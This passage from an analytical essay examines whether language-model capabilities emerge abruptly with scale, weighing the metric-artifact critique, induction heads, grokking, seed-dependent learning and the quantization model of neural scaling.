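The last column of the table shows how wide the gaps between models were. OpenAI trained nothing between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters in the GPT-3 family, and Gopher's largest model was about 40 times the size of the next. A steady rise in MMLU scores across either gap would have looked much the same on the published graph as a sudden jump. So a threshold of 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs for MMLU means only that the improvement came somewhere between about 10²² FLOPs and that figure. LaMDA's 13 sizes allow a more precise estimate, but most families had only three or four.

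A threshold also marks the point where scores rise above chance, and a model at that point can still get most problems wrong. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for three-digit arithmetic in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, but in Brown and colleagues' own tests, the model of that size solved fewer than one in ten three-digit problems. Guessing a three-digit sum almost never works, so even a few correct answers put a model above chance. Accuracy improved more somewhere between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

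Developers usually trained only one model of each size because of the cost. When Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug had left some test material in GPT-3's training data, they could not afford to train it again. Two training runs of the same size can produce different results, so a single low score might have been bad luck. Some tests were also very small. A BIG-bench task on logical arguments, which Wei and colleagues counted as emergent, had only 32 questions. Wei and colleagues also acknowledged that scoring only exact answers could make gradual improvement look sudden.

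### Smaller models that passed the same tests

Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 BIG-bench tasks in their data, including logic puzzles and questions in Persian, GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model scored near chance, while the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better. That version of PaLM had about a third of GPT-3's parameters and used slightly less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggested that the difference might come from better training data, with more code and more languages, and from changes to the model's design. Nobody had tested each change separately because doing so would have cost too much.

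The model size needed to follow instructions fell within months. Researchers at Google had found that training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and started to help only at 68 billion. Another group soon got a similar improvement from a model with 11 billion parameters and a different network design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and people rated its answers above those of much larger models.

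Training on the task itself can lower a threshold even further. Liu and colleagues tested a version of PaLM with one billion parameters on Word in Context. It scored 51.6% when they only prompted it with the questions and 66.4% after they trained it on a group of language tests that included this one. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) reports that GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, learned to add and subtract when researchers trained it to split numbers into their digits, although multiplication remained too hard. A model too small to show an ability when prompted may therefore be large enough to learn it. But an ability that developers train for directly is no longer evidence for premise 2.

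It also matters whether scale means parameters or compute. Chinchilla passed MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about the same compute, because DeepMind trained it on four times as much text. Even smaller models can be trained on much more text. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount of text Meta used for Llama 3, takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. That is more than twice GPT-3's training compute, for a model that would be small by the standards of 2020.

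A claim that a capability appears at scale X is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the training data, the network design and how the testers prompted the model. The early results support premise 1 within a family of models trained alike, where larger models passed tests that smaller ones failed. These results don't establish a minimum size for any ability. A capability may arrive earlier than forecasters expect from a graph of model size, because the graph leaves out other factors that help produce it.

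## Are the sudden jumps an effect of how answers are scored?

The early scaling studies found jumps in scores, which depend on the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a number. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric produced many of these jumps. On their account, models improve steadily as they grow, but a metric that gives no credit for near misses hides the early progress and makes the later progress look abrupt. They were challenging a narrower claim than premise 1, because they defined an emergent ability as a change that is both sharp and unpredictable, whereas premise 1 requires only that larger models have capabilities that smaller ones lack.

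### How steady improvement can produce a steep curve

The explanation starts from a scaling law. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law:

loss = (N / c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that the loss shrinks as N grows. Since the loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the chance of getting that token right,

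p = exp(−(N / c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards one. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and that the metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if every token is right. If an error on one token makes an error on the others no more or less likely, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

Token edit distance instead counts the tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving aside additions and deletions, its expected value is about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same improvement:

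| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy (p⁵) | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 60% of the errors but adds only 30 points of exact-match accuracy. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 removes half as many errors but adds 44 points. Most of the gain in exact-match accuracy therefore comes after the model has stopped making most of its token errors.

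A small test exaggerates the effect. The first model in the table gets half of its tokens right but would probably score zero on a test of 20 questions, so a reader of the graph would conclude that it could not do the task at all. The wide gaps in size between the early models exaggerate the effect further.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the answer is usually a single token. A model gets full credit once the correct option is its most probable one, and nothing before that. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.40 to 0.49 leaves the score on that question at zero, and raising it to 0.51 takes the score to one. The Brier score changes gradually because it measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. All-or-nothing scoring best explains a sudden jump in the test average if many questions cross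 the threshold at about the same model size. If they cross at widely different sizes, the average will rise gradually even with this scoring.

### Are errors on different tokens independent?

Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but defend it as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves. The assumption fails for arithmetic because one missed carry can make several digits wrong.

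Clustered errors weaken the effect. If a model's mistakes tend to fall in the same answers, it will get more answers entirely right than p^L implies. In the extreme case, where the tokens in each answer are either all right or all wrong, exact-match accuracy equals p and the distortion disappears. So the formula may overstate how much of a jump the metric can explain. For GPT-3, however, Schaeffer and colleagues found that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

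The assumption that errors are independent fits newer models less well. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list. The formula for independent errors did not match the results, and their analysis suggests that the errors are correlated. They propose that small inaccuracies build up in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and that the model picks a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. This would keep accuracy close to 100% on short tasks before it drops on longer ones. The study concerns how accuracy changes with the length of a task rather than the size of a model, so it leaves open how sharply abilities appear with scale.

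### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. They asked four versions of the model, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped at the largest size. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. Only the scoring had changed, so the difference between the two results came entirely from the metric.

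"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also tested the models on many more problems, scored by exact match. Every model, including the smallest, now did better than chance. The small models had seemed to lack the ability partly because they succeeded too rarely for a short test to detect.

These results are persuasive evidence about the effect of the metric, but weaker evidence that performance improves smoothly with scale. The largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next one, so the four data points cannot show whether performance rises gradually or jumps somewhere between those two sizes.

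Their second test was a survey of published results from BIG-bench. They reasoned that if a jump reflects a change in the model, it should appear under most sensible metrics. Using an automatic measure, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That share is weaker evidence if BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics often, since common metrics would account for many of the cases anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues add that some jumps would probably appear by chance among so many combinations of task, metric and model family.

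*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also examined Google's LaMDA, the only model family besides GPT-3 whose outputs were available for the analysis. It took BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

Finally, they set out to create jumps in image-processing networks, where as far as they knew nobody had reported any. One set of networks learned to compress small photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted a rebuilt image as a success only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks learned to classify handwritten characters, and their accuracy on single characters rose gradually. Requiring several correct classifications in a row turned this rise into a jump.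 These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

### Does partial credit matter if the answer is wrong?

In his blog post on emergence, Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but doubts that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants exactly 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to measure whether the model can add, and any rule for assigning that credit would be arbitrary. Edit distance, for example, treats 37 and 98 as equally good answers because each has one wrong digit.

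Sanmi Koyejo, the Stanford paper's senior author, disagrees and thinks near misses should earn partial credit. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) illustrates this with the sum 100 + 278. Both 376 and −9.34 are wrong, but 376 seems a far better answer. The two sides are measuring different things. Partial credit is more useful for tracking how a model changes, and exact match is more useful for deciding whether to rely on it.

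The difference grows with the length of the task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same arithmetic to work that takes many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, H is about 69, and at 99.9% it is about 693. The average step score rises by only 0.9 percentage points, but the model can now complete tasks ten times as long.

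To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The models did not have to plan anything or know any facts. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but larger models kept an accurate total for many more turns. Even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

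Their experiment also counts against the assumption that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. The models made more mistakes when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, though models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. The formula for H is therefore only a rough guide, but it explains why a gradual change in p can make a sudden difference to what people can use a model for. This is compatible with the Stanford explanation, which concerns what causes the sudden jumps rather than whether they matter.

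### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Wei also argues that some jumps are not only an effect of exact-match scoring. Part of the evidence comes from the 2022 survey of emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped. In models with up to about 27 billion parameters, the scores stayed near chance, but the loss was already falling.

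This supports the Stanford account, since it shows progress that the usual scores had hidden. But on the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve also bent, falling faster from about the model size where the scores began to rise sharply. The results for smaller models did not indicate where this would happen. Wei highlights the task of converting words from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling, where the bend is large. A change of metric cannot easily explain the bend, because the Stanford derivation starts from loss as a smooth quantity.

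Less secure evidence against this explanation comes from Wei and colleagues, who rescored three tasks with every metric that BIG-bench offered, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for words that overlap with a reference answer. The jumps remained, but partial credit does not guarantee a smooth curve. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, scores under both metrics dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for example from 5% to 10%. BLEU can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because it also counts matching four-word sequences.

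On multiple-choice questions, a falling loss can be misleading. Wei and colleagues found that as LaMDA grew, the loss fell on the wrong options as well as the correct one, which they attribute to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. The two losses began to separate only at a certain size, and accuracy rose at about the same point. Below that size, there is little sign that larger models were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

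Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) examined this more systematically in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them at regular intervals on 12 sets of questions. They plotted scores against the average loss on the training text instead of against model size. The results for all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained long enough to reach a given loss did as well as a larger model with the same loss.

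Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the tests, but on the other four they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU; C-Eval, a similar multiple-choice exam in Chinese; and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. Learning how to answer multiple-choice questions probably doesn't explain the delay, because scores on a reading test in much the same format rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that scores on the four tests rose later because the tests are harder.

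Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the turning point remained. They did not do this for the mathematics problems, so exact-match scoring could still be responsible for the delay there. The 2.2 figure is specific to their training text and tokenization, so other developers cannot use it as a general threshold. Scores also rose gradually once the loss had passed the threshold, so the results show a delayed start to improvement rather than a sudden jump.

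Du and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the Stanford test with LaMDA. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore show only that a model has become less overconfident. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the score improved before the threshold but was still no better than 0.75. They argue that LaMDA followed the same pattern, and that only its largest version beat guessing on the four tasks in the Stanford test. This argument about LaMDA depends on their inference about how the Stanford researchers scaled the scores.

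Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem with a version of the Brier score that depends only on the correct option's share of the probability given to the listed options. They applied it to 56 models. On a set of questions in Persian, where accuracy had jumped, this score improved smoothly. On MMLU and a BIG-bench arithmetic test, it still rose sharply after a long flat stretch.

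Performance was changing even while the average stayed flat. Wu and Lo sorted the questions by how badly the smaller models did on them. On the hardest, performance got worse with scale before it got better. On the easiest, it rose, fell and then rose again. These opposite trends roughly cancelled out, and the average rose sharply only when both groups were improving. One hard question asks which way heat does *not* flow under the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct answer the lowest probability of the four options and favored one that would have been right without the "not". On a question like this, a model that has learned some physics but overlooks the "not" will do worse than one that guesses.

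### Smooth does not mean predictable

The original paper also claimed that continuous metrics make progress predictable. Its first author, Rylan Schaeffer, later helped to show that this is often untrue of multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the calculation from loss to accuracy step by step in five model families. On a set of science questions, they measured how strongly each question's score correlated with training compute. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when they looked only at the probability of the correct answer among all possible tokens, but for only about 40% when they compared the correct answer with the other options.

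Scores become hard to predict because they also depend on how the model spreads probability across the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it all goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. Predicting accuracy therefore also requires predicting how the probabilities of particular wrong options will change. Switching to the Brier score did not help, because it depends on the wrong options too.

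Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had raised a related objection in Quanta Magazine, that the Stanford paper does not explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show an abrupt improvement or when, so the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense. Whether better methods can forecast the abilities is a separate question from whether the curves are smooth.

### Why larger models still have the abilities

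*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal activity. Some of this evidence comes from following a single model through training, which is not the same as comparing models of different sizes. The survey also leaves open which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

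A steep curve under exact match is poor evidence of a sudden change inside a model, because the curve could have the same shape if accuracy on each token rose slightly with each increase in size. Anyone who claims a sudden change needs a continuous metric, enough test questions to detect rare successes, and models at closely spaced sizes.

None of this implies that large models lack the abilities. A model that gets 99% of its tokens right produces 95% of five-token answers correctly, whichever metric a researcher uses, and one that gets half of them right almost always fails. Quanta Magazine reported that nobody disputes that large models can complete tasks that smaller ones cannot. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some of the reported cases of emergence are mirages, but they write that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

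Their own formula gives an estimate of the underlying improvement. If accuracy is p^L, its logarithm is proportional to the loss per token, whatever the length of the answer. On three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored below 10% and the full model scored 80%. Under the formula, the loss on the answer's digits must have fallen at least tenfold. Over the same increase in size, the scaling law for ordinary text predicts that average loss falls by about 18%. Addition may have improved smoothly, but it improved far faster than text prediction in general, and scoring the answers differently does not make that improvement smaller.

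The critique changes how one should read premise 1. The smaller GPT-3 models solved some of the sums, but too few for the original tests to register, so it was too strong to call their ability to add "absent". The premise is easier to defend as the claim that larger models can reliably do things that smaller ones do rarely or not at all. The forecasting version of the argument is compatible with this reading because it does not depend on sudden jumps.

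## What changes inside a network when a capability appears?

Premise 3 is that new capabilities come from changes inside the network that carry over to new tasks. Test scores are poor evidence for this because a steep curve may reflect only the scoring method. Some researchers therefore examine the networks themselves. They often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and compare those from before and after a capability appears. These comparisons cover one model at different stages of training, not models of different sizes.

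### How attention heads work

A transformer represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer. In most models, each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a second part that processes each token separately.

For each token, an attention head assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to one. The head sets the weights by comparing a "query" computed from the current token with a "key" computed from each of these tokens, and better matches get larger weights. It then adds information from the tokens to the current token's list of numbers, in proportion to their weights. Together, the weights make up the head's attention pattern.

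The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, and a model with seven billion parameters typically has about a thousand. Barez and colleagues note that heads are interchangeable before training and develop distinct functions during it.

### Induction heads

The induction head is the first well-studied case of a mechanism forming abruptly. It continues patterns from earlier in the text. If token B followed token A earlier, and A has just appeared again, the induction head makes B more probable.

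When a sequence contains A followed by B and A appears again, a model can predict B using two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the next, so B carries a record that A came before it. When A reappears, the induction head in the later layer gives a high weight to any token with such a record, in this case B, and raises its probability. This works for any A and B, even in random strings the model has never encountered, so it is a procedure rather than a store of common phrases.

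Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training at the AI company Anthropic. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the rise. The change made a visible bump in the average loss curve, which learning arithmetic would barely affect.

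The models' predictions changed as expected. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, they got better at completing the recurring name "Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads caused the improvement. One-layer models cannot combine two heads in this way, and they never formed induction heads or gained much in-context learning. The researchers then altered the design so that a head's key could include the previous token, which allows a single layer to form induction heads. With this change, the improvement occurred in one-layer models too, and it came earlier in deeper ones. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not remove heads from their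 largest models, for which they had only about 15 checkpoints. The evidence for those models is that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved, and both changes might have had a common cause, such as the network learning to combine its layers.

Models of very different sizes ended up with about the same level of in-context learning by this measure, and a two-layer network can have induction heads. Induction heads are therefore an example of sudden learning, but not of an ability that only large models have.

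Later work has complicated the idea of one dramatic moment in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their weight on the first token regardless of the text. In models with about a billion parameters, the number of training tokens needed to form each type differed by a factor of 10 to 20, and one type developed gradually while the other developed in a sharp jump. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time an induction head takes to appear in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long.

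### Do induction heads explain learning from examples?

Olsson and colleagues mostly measured in-context learning in a broad sense, as the benefit of having more text to draw on. The diagnostic version of the argument depends heavily on a narrower sense, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) directly tested learning from examples in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose output encodes the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find function vector heads, they averaged a head's output over prompts for a task, then inserted that average into other prompts after shuffling the example answers. If the correct answer became more probable, the head carried information about the task.

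On 19 tasks with ten examples each, disabling function vector heads lowered the models' accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while leaving the strongest function vector heads intact did about as little damage as disabling heads at random.

In the Pythia models, a family of open models released with checkpoints from throughout training, induction heads formed abruptly at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, so Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism may help the more complex one develop. They did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

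So the best-known abrupt change inside language models is probably not the main mechanism behind learning from examples, at least in models of this size. Premise 3 could still be true, because it requires a change inside the network but not a sudden one.

### Grokking

Grokking is a different kind of sudden change, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later handles examples it has not seen. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered it in a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters (*Grokking*, 2022). One task was division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. For example, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The researchers trained the network on half of the 9,312 possible problems. They represented each number by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 3 comes after 2.

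Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all the training problems right. It showed very little sign of solving problems left out of training until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to master them. By then it could give answers it had never been shown, so it had learned more than a list of answers. Inside networks trained on addition modulo 97, the researchers found the numbers arranged in a circle, which matches how this arithmetic wraps around from 96 to 0.

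This gives some support to Gwern's conjecture that training comes to favour a general procedure over memorised sums. On a related task, near the smallest amount of data that worked, removing one percentage point of the possible problems from the training set made the network take 40% to 50% longer to generalise. Weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero during training, helped more than anything else the researchers tried, as one might expect if the procedure is the more compact solution. On a more complicated formula, however, the network only memorised, even with 95% of the problems to learn from.

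Grokking also depends on the training setup. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from arithmetic tasks like these.

Grokking, in which a network starts to do well on test problems long after it has mastered its training data, is a poor model for most of the jumps people report in language models, because those usually do not follow a long period of perfect training scores. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a pattern that is probably closer. In its experiments, networks saw each example only once and did badly on both training and test problems until they suddenly mastered the task. Before that, useful internal features had built up gradually without improving the answers. A sudden change in what a network can do may therefore be the last step of a slow change inside it.

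### Capabilities that arrive at random times

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that an internal change produces a capability. It examines Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. These runs differed in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

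Baherwani and colleagues counted a capability as present once the correct token was the model's most probable one. One test was copying a sequence: the prompt counted from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model had to predict 9. Other tests were repeating the end of an earlier word, continuing a numbered list, and identifying whether John or Mary was receiving something in a sentence about them.

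Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the sequence, but all ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. The step at which a model learned to do it varied widely between runs of the same size, but on average it came earlier in larger models. In the runs plotted in detail, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this, because probability is a continuous measure. However, most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, and Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, so the jump could have taken as many as two billion tokens.

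The researchers then tried to produce the capability early. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that had the capability and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then ran the same prompt through the preceding checkpoint, forcing one head at a time to use its later pattern, and noted which heads raised the probability of the correct answer most. Forcing the 16 most helpful heads to use their later patterns at once recovered most of the gain, although every parameter still came from the older checkpoint. The older model must already have had most of what it needed to answer correctly, except for attention to the right tokens.

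The patterns often made sense. For copying, they included a head that attends to the previous token and one that finds the token to copy, which together function as an induction head. In the sentence about John and Mary, one head at first put considerable weight on "John" and later shifted most of it to "Mary".

This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, but it applies to one prompt at a time. Different prompts for the same task began to work at different points in training. For copying in the largest models, the sets of 16 heads for two prompts overlapped by 23% on average. That is well above the 5% expected by chance, but it hardly suggests that copying switches on all at once.

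Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks to investigate why networks take so long to learn attention patterns. In one task, each output was 1 if an odd number of three bits in a 16-bit input were 1, and the network had to learn which three bits mattered for each output. Knowing two of them doesn't help, because the third can always reverse the answer, so partial progress does little to reduce the loss. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped each time the network found the right bits for another output. When they nudged the attention heads towards the right bits from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

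Another task required the network to attend to a few neighbouring cells in a row. With 512 cells it made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the same kind of nudge it learned the task immediately. Adding heads improved the results on both tasks. The researchers suspect that each head searches for a pattern independently, so a larger network has more chances to find it. If so, scale makes learning more likely, but no particular size is required.

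### Why gradual improvement can look like a jump

If chance determines when a model acquires a capability, it can also determine whether the model acquires it before training ends. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined this by training small transformers to add numbers, with 200 random seeds for each model size. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test examples had 40, so a model could pass only by generalizing to longer numbers.

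At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some models doing the task fairly well and others mostly failing. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the accuracy of those runs rose mostly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one scores zero:

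| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 8 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 16 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The chance of success passes one half between sizes 4 and 8, but nothing special happens there. With these figures, developers who trained one model of each size would still have a 53% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90%, and the jump could easily appear at a different size in a second set of runs. In most of the remaining cases, the scores would rise and then fall again at a larger size.

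Zhao and colleagues saw either a steady rise or a sudden jump in performance across model sizes, depending on which seed they followed. The clusters remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. So individual models differed sharply in what they had learned, even though the odds of learning it changed gradually.

The networks still had to reach a minimum size. Successful runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers in one series and two heads per layer in another, but most runs did not succeed until the networks were larger. A researcher who trained only one network at each size would probably have overestimated the threshold.

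Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train hundreds of large language models from scratch, so they looked for the same pattern in existing ones. They took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They report 80 runs per setting, though an appendix gives 20 for some results on the larger model.

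When 5% of the mixture was MMLU questions, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or higher. When the share exceeded 20%, every copy scored in the higher range. The larger model consistently scored in that range at a 10% share. The smaller model's split at 10% also appeared in its loss on MMLU, where a statistical test ruled out a single cluster, but its loss on the training text formed one smooth cluster.

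But the MMLU result is weak evidence about knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, so a model near zero is failing to give valid answers. The groups differed mainly in whether a model had relearned the multiple-choice format. The copies with missing layers were also only a substitute for independently trained models, since they all inherited most of their parameters from the same original.

A test of English grammar came closer to showing a difference in understanding. The models had to turn statements into questions, and their training examples of this task fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Three-layer models applied neither rule consistently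 and scored around 70%. Six-layer models were more systematic, but luck influenced which rule they learned. Most scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had thoroughly learned the wrong rule.

### How separate skills can add up to a smooth loss curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation for how a model's average loss can fall smoothly even if it acquires skills abruptly. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, such as facts or procedures, each of which it has either learned or not. They also assume that predicting any one token requires at most one unit. Some units are needed far more often than others, and models learn the most frequently needed ones first.

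Suppose that the probability of needing skill number k is proportional to k^−1.5. The values of k^−1.5 for all the skills add up to 2.612, so the probabilities are

p(k) = k^−1.5 / 2.612

The most common skill is then needed for 38% of tokens, the fourth for about 5% and the hundredth for 0.04%. Let the loss on a token be a if the model has the necessary skill and b if it does not. A model that has learned the first n skills has an average loss of

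L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n + 1) + p(n + 2) + …]

The bracket is the share of tokens that need a skill the model lacks. When n is large, the sum of k^−1.5 over those missing skills is close to the area under the curve k^−1.5 from n to infinity, which is 2n^−0.5. Dividing by 2.612 gives

L(n) − a ≈ 0.77 × (b − a) × n^−0.5

This is a power law, like the scaling laws for real models. Because 4^−0.5 is one half, learning four times as many skills halves the remaining loss. A model with 100 skills still has 7.7% of the loss that skills can remove, and one with 400 has 3.8%. The model learns each skill all at once, but the 101st lowers the remaining share by only about 0.04 percentage points, so the curve looks smooth.

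The same reasoning applies to model size and data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, quadrupling a model's parameters quadruples the number of skills it can hold, which halves the remaining loss. Suppose instead that learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples. Skill n comes up D × p(n) times in a training set of D examples, so the number of skills learned grows as D^(2/3). The remaining loss then falls as D^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as much data.

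The exponent of 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple, but real language models improve much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the size of Pythia models, after leaving out the largest one, which didn't fit the trend. With that exponent, halving the remaining loss would take more than four thousand times as many skills.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" shows that many abrupt gains in capability can add up to a smooth fall in average loss. The paper describes small networks trained on 500 artificial puzzles, some much more frequent than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell along a power law.

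Whether language models learn this way is much less certain. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that predicting those tokens draws on several skills, but admit that gradual learning may be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

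"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for individual skills in a small language model by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters affected the model's predictions of them. Many groups were coherent, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes roughly followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The paper's theory predicted −1.08, but the method was too imprecise for the difference to count for or against the theory.

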